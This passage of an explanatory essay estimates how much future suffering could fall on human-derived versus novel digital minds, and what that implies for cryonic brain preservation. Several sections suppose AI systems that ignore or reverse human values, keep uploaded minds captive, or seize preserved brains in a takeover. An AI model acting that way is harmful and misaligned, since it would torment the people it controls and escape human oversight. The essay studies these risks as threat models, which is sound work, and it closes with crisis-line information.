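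AI Impacts has also asked about outcomes that are "extremely bad" in the long run, with human extinction as the example. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. In an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three.

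None of these figures measures suffering risk. A painless extinction counts as extremely bad, and so does a future in which AI keeps people comfortable but powerless. A future in which humans flourish while trillions of novel digital minds suffer might not count, because the questions concern humanity. The chance of inescapable captivity could also exceed the 10 per cent figure, since a private owner could torment an upload while humans still controlled governments.

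Other forecasts define disaster in ways that also leave out suffering. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, set the threshold for one of its 2026 questions at AI killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. A controller that kept everyone alive in misery would not meet that threshold.

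### The missing question

None of these researchers asked how likely it is that a controller will hold a human mind in lasting misery and refuse to let it die. Someone might try to fill the gap by multiplying the answers they did collect:

0.40 × 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.20 ≈ 0.007

The result, 0.7 per cent, does not estimate the probability of the whole scenario. The 40 per cent is the neuroscientists' estimate of the chance that emulating an animal from its preserved brain is possible in theory, not of the chance that anyone will scan a human. The 88 per cent also concerns what is possible in principle. The 10 per cent includes extinction, which might leave nobody to scan. The 20 per cent is a share of participants rather than a probability, and counts those who expected digital minds to fare badly overall if machine learning produces the first one. The calculation also leaves out whether the controller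 would keep its power and whether it would deny the minds an exit.

Better questions would not be enough if different people answered them. Suppose experts must judge two conditions, which they treat as independent, and the average answer for each is 42.5 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 18 per cent for both conditions together. But perhaps half the experts give 75 per cent to both conditions and the other half give 10 per cent to both. The average of their own combined estimates is then:

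(0.75² + 0.10²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.29

If every expert instead gives one condition a 75 per cent probability and the other 10 per cent, each expert's combined estimate is 7.5 per cent. The combined estimates in the two cases differ by a factor of nearly four, but nobody could tell which case was true if a separate panel judged each condition.

Wording can make an even larger difference. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds for 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to wording and bias in who takes part among the well-documented problems with expert surveys.

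A more useful survey would ask the same people about every step in the scenario, separately for each kind of controller. As a start, Caviola and Saad want future surveys to cover catastrophes that befall digital minds and to ask what would follow if the first digital minds were conscious brain emulations.

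## How much expected suffering falls on human minds

Surveys have not covered how likely captivity without exit is or who the victims would be. A rough calculation can still show whether human-derived minds would bear a large or tiny share of future suffering. *Expected suffering* is the amount of suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, summed over all futures.

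Digital minds might suffer on a large scale in at least five ways, or channels:

- A controller holds human-derived minds captive.
- An AI invents and simulates people to study or predict human behaviour.
- An AI's worker programs feel pain as they do their jobs.
- Someone creates minds to threaten an opponent who cares about them.
- A controller creates minds because suffering is its goal.

The expected suffering from each channel is a product of six numbers:

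expected suffering = probability × number of minds × share that suffer × intensity × subjective years × chance that such minds are conscious

An intensity of 1 stands for severe human pain. The formula counts every copy separately and measures time as the mind experiences it, although philosophers dispute both choices.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a controller uploads 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than are alive today, and runs 1,000 copies of each, making 10¹³ suffering minds. In a different future, an AI runs 10²⁰ novel digital minds for the same length of time, and the suffering of each counts a thousandth as much. That would be right if one in ten of them suffered, at a tenth of the intensity, and there was a one-in-ten chance that such minds are conscious. The novel minds' suffering is then equivalent to that of:

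10²⁰ × 10⁻³ = 10¹⁷ uploads

This is 10,000 times the human total, so the human future would have to be 10,000 times more probable to contribute as much expected suffering. That is impossible if the future with novel minds has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the two futures are equally probable, human-derived minds bear about 0.01 per cent of the expected suffering.

Changing one input at a time shows how fragile this result is.

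| Change | Human total | Novel total | How many times more probable the human future must be to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |
| A million copies of each person | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10 |
| Only a million people uploaded | 10⁹ | 10¹⁷ | 100 million |
| Human captivity lasts 10,000 times longer | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ novel minds | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 0.1 |
| 10²⁵ novel minds | 10¹³ | 10²² | 1 billion |
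| Each novel mind counts a millionth as much | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10 |

The number of minds and the length of their suffering affect the estimate most, because each could plausibly vary by a factor of a million or more. Preventing minds from dying matters because it prolongs their suffering. If human captives suffer 10,000 times as long as novel minds that an indifferent AI soon deletes, their total suffering equals that of 10,000 times as many novel minds, at equal intensity.

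However, numbers and durations both depend on hardware. Suppose an upload needs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a simpler novel mind needs 10¹². A novel mind whose suffering counts a thousandth as much then produces as much suffering per operation as an upload. The factor of 10,000 comes entirely from hardware, since the novel minds use 10³² operations a second and the uploads use 10²⁸. If an upload needs 10²² operations a second instead, the novel minds also produce 10 million times as much suffering per operation. Estimating how much computing each kind of mind would get, and how much suffering each operation would produce, is therefore more useful than arguing about head counts.

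Even if human minds bear a small share of the expected suffering, the amount can still be large. Adding 10²⁰ suffering novel minds to a future lowers the human share of the total but does not reduce how much any human captive suffers.

### All five channels together

The next table gives invented inputs for every channel, rounded to powers of ten. They serve only to show how the channels compare.

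| Channel | Probability | Minds | Share suffering | Intensity | Years | Chance conscious | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive human-derived minds | 10⁻³ | 10¹³ | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Simulated people | 10⁻² | 10¹⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Suffering worker programs | 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10¹⁷ |
| Minds created as threats | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
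| Minds created because suffering is the goal | 10⁻⁶ | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 10²³ |

The least probable channel, a controller that wants suffering, accounts for almost all of the expected suffering. Such a controller would use all the hardware it could get, and Bostrom estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. On these guesses, captive human-derived minds bear one ten-billionth of the total. If we leave out this channel, worker programs account for over 99 per cent and the captives for about 0.01 per cent.

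Simulated people might think and suffer as humans do, but they are novel digital minds because nobody modelled them on a particular person. They belong in an estimate of how much suffering falls on *human-like* minds, but not in an estimate for someone afraid for herself or her family.

### Worker programs that might suffer

Pain helps animals avoid damage and learn from mistakes. Sotala and Gloor reason that because pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to do that job, so a superintelligence might build it into its robots and software. They call such programs *suffering subroutines*. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to cooperate with one another, but a superintelligence with no rivals would not need to cooperate.

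These workers might also have few pleasures to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build skills and friendships. An AI that tightly controlled its workers might want the specific responses but have little use for play and exploration.

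A controller could cause this suffering without being hostile. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that cares only about humans or sufficiently human-like minds, and so ignores suffering in its own subroutines. In another example, an AI wants to maximise happiness and accepts Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that space colonisation is delayed. If designing painless workers took even a few extra minutes, such an AI might decide not to wait.

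DiGiovanni compares the channel to slavery, in which owners mostly wanted labour and disregarded the suffering it caused. The expected suffering depends on how hard it is to build a capable worker that doesn't suffer. Even slight concern would prevent the suffering if this is easy, but a controller might not bother if it is hard.

Many AI systems learn from numerical rewards. A negative reward is poor evidence of suffering, although people sometimes compare it to pain. In a task with a fixed number of steps, adding 10 to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, even if it turns every penalty into a bonus. What produces suffering is an open question. Sotala and Gloor note that if very simple algorithms can suffer, a careless AI will probably run huge numbers of them, whereas if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, programs that suffer may be much rarer.

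Giving workers an exit would hardly reduce their total suffering, because the controller could replace each one that left with a fresh copy. That total depends on how many workers are running at any time, and the suffering could continue for a billion years even if no individual lasted a day. An exit would matter more for captive human minds, because a controller who wants a particular person has no substitute for her.

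### Why a controller that wanted suffering might not choose humans

A controller that valued suffering for its own sake would want as much of it as possible from each unit of energy. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) imagines future computing hardware running programs with just the features needed for pleasure or pain. He calls hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy *hedonium*, and hardware that produces the most pain *dolorium*. He argues that if a civilisation spent even a modest part of a galaxy's resources on either, all human and animal feeling would be negligible in comparison.

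The strongest argument for a small human share is that human minds are an inefficient way to produce suffering. A human brain devotes much of its activity to seeing, moving and talking, and a mind designed only to suffer could do without most of that. Human pain also evolved to help people survive, so there is no reason to expect it to be the most intense pain possible. A controller that cared only about the total amount of suffering would probably delete its human captives and use the hardware for minds that produce more of it.

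Shulman set out to compare pleasure with pain. He expects that the best hardware could produce equal amounts of each per unit of energy, so a civilisation with even weak benevolence would probably create more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes suffering less likely to outweigh happiness overall, but point out that the same technology makes astronomical suffering more likely.

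A commenter under Shulman's post doubted the symmetry, because stimulating nerves can easily cause terrible pain but not comparable pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution had wired animals that way and that designers of artificial minds need not copy it. The Center for Reducing Suffering replied that if pleasure is only relief from needs and cravings, there may be nothing beyond perfect contentment to weigh against the worst suffering. These objections matter for judging whether the future would be good overall, but the human share of expected suffering depends on how optimised suffering compares with human suffering.

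Knutsson (2017) questions whether anyone can make such comparisons. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposal defines a unit of pain as the smallest difference that a subject can notice, but a program might pass through an enormous number of such differences without suffering severely in any sense that matters. The claim that an optimised mind would suffer 1,000 times as much per joule as an upload may therefore have no clear meaning.

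His objection weakens any precise ratio, including those in the tables, but some comparisons still hold. If engineers remove the unused abilities from an upload of a person in pain, and it then runs on a tenth of the hardware but feels the same pain, the smaller version is more efficient on any definition.

Knutsson also notes that Shulman's comparison leaves out the work of inventing the hardware and software. A controller with a saved human mind already has something that can suffer, while an optimised design might take years of research. This could matter a great deal to a human sadist with one computer, but less to a superintelligence that expected to last for millions of years, because it would do the research once and benefit from it for the rest of that time.

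### Reasons to expect more human victims

We know that humans can suffer, and much of that evidence also applies to a faithful upload. We have less evidence about novel minds, but this only slightly narrows the gap in expected suffering. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median estimate of the chance that brain simulations could be conscious in principle was only about 1.3 times the estimate for machine-learning systems. The worked comparison already assumes just a one-in-ten chance that novel minds are conscious, and that chance would have to be 10,000 times lower for their expected suffering to fall to the level of human minds.

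Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that only brain-like minds can be conscious. If so, human-derived minds would bear all the suffering in the worked comparison. Otherwise they would bear about 0.01 per cent. Their average share across the two possibilities is about 20 per cent, but their share of *expected* suffering is still close to 0.01 per cent, because nearly all the expected suffering comes from the possibility with vastly more victims. People who disagree about the human share may be using different averages.

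A sign-flipped goal gives a better reason to expect human victims. A controller with such a goal would minimise V, the function that captures what people care about, which need not mean maximising suffering in general. If V covers only human beings, the controller has no reason to make other kinds of mind suffer, even if they could be made to suffer more efficiently.

An essay on near misses on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, explains that if an AI's values were reversed, its victims would depend on what the original values were. If people had persuaded the AI's designers to care about insects, a sign flip would fill the future with tormented insects as well. The essay estimates that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might simulate roughly 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. If the original values counted a cow's suffering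 as a tenth of a human's, the 28 cows would count as 2.8 people, and the reversed AI would do more harm by simulating cows. It would choose whichever kind of mind had the most weight in the original values per unit of computation. People would be the main victims only if those values were narrowly human-centred.

If the controller gave extra weight to people who already exist, it would want to keep them, but they might not be a large share of its victims. On many moral views, creating happy people is neutral but creating miserable people is bad. A controller that reversed such a view would also have a reason to create new victims.

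Let *q* be the chance that a controller with suffering as its goal uses human-derived minds, and *E* the amount of suffering that the most efficient novel minds produce for each unit that human minds produce on the same hardware. The human share of the expected suffering in that channel is:

q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × E)

| Chance that the controller uses human minds (*q*) | Share if novel minds are no more efficient (*E* = 1) | Share if they are 1,000 times as efficient (*E* = 1,000) |
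|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |

This channel accounted for most of the expected suffering in the table of five channels, so these figures affect the overall human share more than any figures for ordinary captivity. If novel minds are no more efficient than human minds, even a 1 per cent chance that a sign-flipped controller would target captured humans raises the human share from one ten-billionth to about 1 per cent. If novel minds are 1,000 times as efficient, humans bear less than a tenth of the suffering even when they are almost certain to be the target. Most of the disagreement about the human share is therefore about the values of *q* and *E*, and there is little evidence for either.

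### Copying human minds for work

The number of living people does not firmly limit the number of human-derived minds. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that both brain emulations and advanced successors to today's AI would take far more computing power to develop than to run. Soon after creating either kind, a company could therefore copy it cheaply and sell its labour. If emulations became the standard workers, human-derived minds might fill the hardware that the table assigned to novel programs.

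Emulations put to work wouldn't necessarily be miserable. Sotala and Gloor contrast Bostrom's warning that anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive with Hanson's expectation that working emulations would generally be happy. Companies would also need a reason to prefer emulations to machine learning systems, which are far ahead in development and don't need to spend computing power on reproducing a brain.

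Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whom a company creates in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, in a state resembling dreaming or psychosis, before her mind partly works. She then needs about another million years of trial and error to think coherently. Real emulations may never be developed in a similar way, but the example suggests that developing a single human-like worker could involve more subjective years of confusion or distress than holding a thousand captives for a thousand years each.

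Emma also doesn't fit the usual categories, because her mind comes from human brains but isn't a copy of anyone's. In the same story, the company is still far from being able to upload a particular person. Human-like minds could therefore bear much of the future's suffering even if none of it fell on captured individuals.

### How researchers rank the channels

Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) lists four ways that colonising space might multiply suffering: spreading wild animals to other planets, simulating conscious creatures, running suffering subroutines, and something nobody has thought of. Captive humans don't get their own category. Tomasik puts the chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, without counting any happiness it would bring. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy,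 so a civilisation that used the rest for computing could run vastly more minds.

One detail of Tomasik's argument suggests that human-like minds would bear a larger share of the expected suffering. He expects humanity's descendants to simulate creatures resembling themselves, which would be more likely to be conscious than the simulations of a random alien species. He also thinks an AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might still experiment on conscious creatures and build workers that suffer.

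*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts suffering risks by cause. *Incidental* risks are side effects of pursuing something else, *agential* risks come from someone who intends harm, and *natural* risks, such as wild animals suffering on many planets, need no powerful agent. Worker programs and simulated people are incidental risks. Threats and cruelty are agential, and human captivity could be either, depending on the controller's motive.

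Baumann also divides the risks by victim, into those that affect humans, animals and artificial minds. He says he concentrates on animals and artificial minds because people are more likely to neglect them, and doesn't claim that human victims are unimportant. He considers natural risks less worrying than the rest, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. Beyond that, he calls the distribution of expected suffering an open question.

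He warns that people tend to judge a vivid example as more representative than it is, and that all the scenarios anyone has described might account for only a small part of the risk. The warning applies especially to human captivity, because an upload begging to die is much easier to picture than a distressed scheduling program. Being easier to picture is no evidence that the upload is a more likely victim.

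The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's guide, uses the same three types. It has made conflict between AI systems a focus of its technical work, which is mainly relevant to minds created as threats. DiGiovanni recommends this work partly because few others do it and it seems less likely to backfire than general work on giving AI human values. We can't infer from this focus which channel contains the most expected suffering, because an organisation can sensibly prioritise a smaller one that it can do something about.

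None of these writers gives a probability for each channel, and none ranks captive human-derived minds first. Their neglect of the subject is weak evidence that the human share is small, because they were all studying suffering in general and had no reason to play down human victims.

### Whether suffering is too narrow a target

Sceptics argue that very few possible futures contain extreme suffering on a vast scale, because most possible arrangements of matter contain no minds and most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. The best futures are also rare among the possibilities, but billions of people want something like them, while hardly anyone wants the worst. Most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than causing suffering, which DiGiovanni lists as a reason to think suffering risks very improbable. Sotala and Gloor similarly argue that people who shape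 the future will usually be trying to make it better.

The argument works well against the idea that an AI would happen to value suffering for its own sake, but it is weaker against suffering as a side effect, such as the misery in factory farms, which hardly anyone wants. An AI could cause such suffering through just one useful process that happened to hurt. Sotala and Gloor add that unplanned changes are more likely to damage what people value than to improve it, since a good life depends on many things going right at once.

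Someone persuaded by the narrow-target argument should therefore lower the probability of the last channel most, which leaves worker programs and simulations with a larger share of the remaining expected suffering. Captive humans also become relatively more important, since some people already want to make others suffer and would need only the technology. For someone who thinks AI systems will rarely cause suffering, on purpose or by accident, human sadists with private uploads may be the most plausible danger left. Human minds could then account for a large share of expected suffering, though the total would be much smaller.

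### Whether tiny probabilities should decide the answer

The essay on Reducing Suffering uses a calculation it presents as simplistic to show how a very improbable outcome can account for most expected suffering. The calculation assumes that the default future contains a millionth of the maximum possible suffering, and that a clean sign flip would produce the maximum. If the probability of a clean sign flip is above one in a million, it contributes more expected suffering than the default future does.

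Philosophers call the general problem *Pascal's mugging*, a term Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a dialogue Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look worthwhile. Anyone who always follows expected value seems bound to pay. Similarly, someone could make any channel dominate the table by imagining enough victims.

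One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible. This would remove the last channel from the table, but the result depends on how people divide up the risks. Ten routes to the same disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 50,000, would all fall below the limit, although together they have a chance of about 1 in 5,000. The probability that a human mind ends up in inescapable captivity is also a sum over many kinds of controller, so someone could exclude all of it by dividing those kinds more finely.

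Another response is to put a ceiling on how bad any future can be. Suppose the ceiling is 10¹⁹ in the table's units, the amount that the worker programs would suffer if they existed and were conscious. Expected suffering from the channel in which suffering is the goal then falls from 10²³ to 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁹ = 10¹³, which equals the figure for captive human minds and is far below the 10¹⁷ for worker programs. But on this view, a controller that had reached the ceiling could torment another trillion minds without making the future any worse, so there would be no point in preventing it.

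Hanson has suggested that the probability of being able to affect a huge number of people should fall as the number rises, because very few people can be in such a position. If the mugger's claim becomes less likely as fast as his promise grows, promising more doesn't help him. But Hanson's argument concerns how much one person can influence. It gives no reason to think that 10²⁵ minds could not suffer, so it leaves the comparison between channels largely unchanged.

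People who accept the expected-value calculation reply that every alternative has similar drawbacks, and that societies already take small probabilities seriously when they regulate nuclear reactors or insure against floods. But those probabilities can be estimated from past accidents and physical theory, whereas nobody can tell whether the chance of a galaxy-wide sign flip is one in a million or one in a trillion. Using the smaller figure would cut the last channel in the table from 10²³ to 10¹⁷, the same as worker programs. When the answer depends so heavily on a number nobody can estimate, it makes sense to rely more on channels with a known mechanism, even though this departs from strict expected value.

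A tiny probability is also a poor guide to action if nobody knows which actions would reduce it. According to the essay on Reducing Suffering, teaching an AI to care about suffering could be what makes a sign flip catastrophic, so the same work might prevent vast suffering or cause it. DiGiovanni accepts that distant effects are very hard to predict, and suggests looking for near-term events that could lock in a bad future, since people have a better chance of foreseeing how their actions will affect those events. One person gaining unchecked power over digital minds is a plausible example, and preventing it would protect both human and novel minds.

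## What the risk implies for brain preservation

Most people have no say over who will control digital minds, but they can decide whether to leave a preserved brain behind when they die. The first person preserved through *cryonics*, the psychology professor James Bedford, died in 1967. In the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, Richard Gibson cites an estimate of about 500 preserved people worldwide, at prices from $48,000 to $200,000. Nobody has revived any of them. Many more people are interested. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found that 20.1 per cent of 249 Swiss adults were interested in preservation or intended to sign up, though some of the researchers work for a company that sells preservation.

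### The wager

Robert Ettinger, who first seriously proposed cryonics, wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". A preserved person gains a second life if revival works and otherwise stays dead, as she would have been anyway. By this reasoning, preservation would be what game theory calls a *weakly dominant* choice, which never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better.

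Gibson compares choosing preservation to Pascal's argument for believing in God. He scores preservation +1 if revival works and −0.5 if it fails and wastes the money. Refusing scores −1 if revival would have worked and 0 if it wouldn't. The −1 counts the missed revival twice, since anyone who refuses ends up dead either way, which Gibson already scores as 0. More seriously, his table omits a revival that works but turns out badly. Friedman's *Low Probability Gambles* omits the same outcome. It treats joining as worthwhile if the chance of revival multiplied by its value exceeds the cost of membership.

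People considering preservation also seem to worry mainly that it will fail. When *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* asked about the most significant risks to revival, the most common answers were that the company would go out of business (48 per cent), revival would be too expensive (47 per cent) and technology would not advance far enough (43 per cent).

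### The trap objection

In a 2024 *Bioethics* article, Story argues that the wager overlooks Trap Situations, his term for bad lives with no exit. He thinks people should take two such cases seriously. In one, a revived person is kept as a specimen by a captor who could also be a superintelligent AI. In the other, an upload earns money for a company. If the upload ran at 10,000 times human speed, 50 calendar years in the company's virtual world would mean 500,000 subjective years of tedium. Story sets aside possibilities that nothing supports, such as our living in a simulation whose makers punish cryonics customers, and a botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain before death, which is hardly worse than no revival.

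Ettinger said unhappy customers could always die or go back into the freezer, but a trapped mind could do neither. This could happen even in a kinder society. Story points out that a virtual world could forbid suicide for generally sound reasons and so trap revived people, whose needs its lawmakers had not considered.

He concludes only that preservation isn't free of risk. It might still be a good gamble, but he doubts that anyone can tell yet. He also objects that revival would probably change a person's preferences and goals so much that she can't judge in advance how good the new life would be. Someone living in 400 BCE would have had the same difficulty judging life in the United States today.

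### How bad revivals change the calculation

Let *p* be the chance that preservation leads to revival, *h* the share of those revivals that are bad and inescapable, *G* the value of a good revival, *B* the badness of a bad one and *C* the cost. Staying dead counts as zero, and the revived person counts as the one who signed up, which some theories of identity deny. Preservation is then worthwhile when:

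p × [(1 − h) × G − h × B] > C

With no bad revivals, this is Friedman's formula. If the cost is negligible, *p* drops out and the condition becomes:

h < G ÷ (G + B)

A low probability of revival therefore doesn't answer the trap objection, because it reduces the chances of good and bad revivals in the same proportion.

McKenzie (2022), in *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death*, suggests valuing a good revival at 10,000 years of healthy life. The table uses that figure and scores a bad year −1 if it is as bad as a healthy year is good.

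| The bad revival | Badness (*B*) | Preservation is worthwhile if the bad share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year at −1, then exit | 1 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 years at −1 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 500,000 years at −1 | 500,000 | 2% |
| 500,000 years at −10 | 5 million | 0.2% |
| 1 billion years at −1 | 1 billion | 0.001% |

The lower rows compare a very long bad life with a much shorter good one. If the good life also lasted 500,000 subjective years, as it could on a fast computer, the limit in the third row would return to 50 per cent. A bad life that is longer or more intense than the good one makes the gamble unfavourable. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh torture would refuse preservation at any chance of a torturous revival.

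McKenzie's own example shows how sensitive the result is. He supposes that preservation costs $10,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, which works out at $100 per expected year of healthy life, about the same as he estimates for malaria nets. If 1 per cent of revivals led to 500,000 bad years, the expected gain would fall from 100 years to:

0.01 × (0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 500,000) = 49

The price per year would roughly double. If 2 per cent of revivals were that bad, the expected gain would be −2 years.

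### What share of revivals might be bad

Nobody has measured what share of revivals would be hostile, and it could be large even if the overall risk is small. In a debate with McKenzie, a forum user guessed that the chance of a suffering risk or something like it was 1 per cent. If every such future included a hostile revival, and the chance of a good revival was 10 per cent, then one revival in 11 would be hostile.

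Cryonics Magazine (2024), published by Alcor, predicts that a world able to revive Alcor's patients would be one where things had gone well. The argument has some force, because cold storage needs regular supplies of liquid nitrogen and patients would probably not survive a long war or a collapse. But it does little to rule out a stable, wealthy tyranny. A humane society might also see no urgent need to revive strangers, while someone who wanted specimens from the twenty-first century would have a strong motive. A humane society would also be less willing to revive a patient who would wake with severe brain damage.

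### Whether hostile controllers would want preserved brains

An AI that wanted human minds could scan living people, whose brains would be easier to use than brains damaged by preservation. McKenzie asks why forced uploading would happen only to preserved people. The forum user replied that a war or an AI uprising might kill the living in ways that ruined their brains but left brain banks intact. Living people can also hide, resist or change their plans, though a capable AI would probably give them no warning.

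McKenzie also argues that preservation doesn't seem to add to suffering risks, because a malevolent AI could simulate new human minds whether or not anyone had chosen preservation. This is a good answer to his post's question of whether charities should fund preservation, since preserving one more brain leaves total suffering unchanged if the AI would create the same number of victims anyway. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to preserve her own brain, because she could become one of the victims. The argument also fails if the controller wants particular people, such as historical specimens or enemies it thinks deserve punishment.

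An indifferent AI might store preserved people and later sell them to aliens. *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, an essay paid for by the preservation company Nectome, counts this possibility in favour of preservation, in the hope that the buyers would be benevolent.

Preservation could also affect the risk for everyone. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* (2026), by one of the researchers who surveyed neuroscientists and doctors, argues that preservation would reduce the pressure to rush AI. It cites a calculation by Bostrom in which a person with 40 years left could expect 1,400 years if superintelligence went well. By that calculation, rushing lengthens expected life unless the chance of annihilation exceeds 97 per cent. If dying people had another way to wait for a cure, they would have less reason to take that gamble. But as the forum user warned, having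 many patients waiting for revival could push people to develop uploading before they had thought through its dangers. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

### Whether the objection applies to all life extension

In replies on *All of AndyMcKenzie's Comments + Replies*, McKenzie says the fear of hostile revival is mostly a general argument against medicine, life extension and having children. Malaria drugs, for example, also keep people alive into a future that might go badly. *Cryonics in the Courtroom* quotes a similar point from 1967, when Ettinger and a co-author asked what parent would hesitate to save a child's life because the child might later be unhappy.

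The mere possibility of future misery is no reason to let someone die, but the risk of it is a much stronger objection to brain preservation than to malaria drugs. Doctors who save a child from malaria can judge her prospects from billions of earlier lives. She will have family and laws to protect her, and her life will end within about a century. A preserved person would wake among strangers, in conditions nobody can predict, and perhaps with no natural limit on how long she could live.

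### Turchin's argument about shares

Turchin has argued that refusing preservation could backfire. If a woman refuses it and asks not to be brought back by other means, a kind AI would respect her wishes. Only an AI that ignored them would recreate her, and many such AIs might treat her badly. Refusal would therefore raise the share of her revivals that are carried out by hostile AIs.

A hypothetical person deciding whether to have her brain preserved faces a million equally likely futures. If she chooses preservation, kind controllers revive her in 900 of them and hostile ones in 100. If she refuses, no kind controller revives her, but hostile ones reconstruct her from records in 70. Refusing raises the hostile share of revivals from 10 to 100 per cent, yet it lowers her chance of a hostile revival from 100 to 70 in a million.

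Turchin thinks the share matters rather than the total, because a person will only find herself in futures where she exists. David Lewis reasoned similarly about Schrödinger's cat. Turchin adds that caring about the total would justify absurd behaviour, such as deliberately forgetting things to become identical to more of one's copies in other worlds.

Counting only the share has worse results. One critic imagines someone who faces ten minutes of suffering at −5,000 per unit of time, followed by death, and who can add ten trillion years at −4,999. The extra years slightly improve the average but make that person's fate far worse. The total chance is the better guide, and by that measure, refusing preservation protects the person considering it. The protection is nearly complete if nobody can rebuild a person from records, which seems likely because records contain so little of a mind. But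 she also gives up the 900 good revivals, so the argument doesn't settle whether she should refuse.

### Revival instructions and their limits

Preservation customers can leave instructions about whether they would accept uploading or only a repaired body, and how reliable the technology should be before anyone tries it on them. According to the essay Nectome paid for, the company's clients can also name world events that would make revival too risky, and Nectome is prepared to cremate their remains if those events occur.

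Suppose 2 per cent of revivals would otherwise bring 500,000 bad years, and the rest 10,000 good ones. Without instructions, each revival has an expected value of −200 years. If an instruction prevented half the bad revivals, at the cost of destroying a tenth of the people who would have had good ones, the expected value would become:

0.9 × 9,800 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 3,820

Real instructions might work much less well:

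- Someone has to carry them out. An Alcor member on an online forum said he would trust a company to do this only if he knew a competent employee who had personally promised to.
- A hostile AI might seize the storage site before anyone recognised the danger.
- A false alarm would destroy people who could have had good lives.
- Cremation does nothing about a scan that someone has already made, and a controller who has revived a person has no need to follow her instructions.

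Durable storage makes the first problem worse. Nectome's method lets remains last at temperatures found in Arctic permafrost, even if the company closes, so they could outlast everyone who agreed to destroy them. Instructions to destroy them work best against dangers that develop slowly while a trustworthy custodian is still in charge, and offer little protection against a sudden takeover by AI.

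### Why none of this is a reason to end one's life

Fear of capture does not justify ending one's life now, although some forum posts treat it as a reason to do so. Ending a life is a certain and permanent loss, both to the person and to the people who love them. The harm it is meant to prevent is speculative. Nobody has measured its probability, and it depends on technology that doesn't exist and may never exist.

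The calculations about preservation concern what happens to a brain after death, so they give staying dead a value of zero. They don't apply to the choice of whether to go on living, because a living person has a life to lose, including good years that may be hard to imagine during a bad period. Anyone worried about revival can decline preservation, and can change their mind later.

Frightening ideas can also feel far more certain than the evidence justifies, especially to someone who is already anxious or depressed. Anyone distressed by these ideas should contact a crisis line or talk to someone they trust, such as a friend, a relative or a doctor. In the United States and Canada, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.
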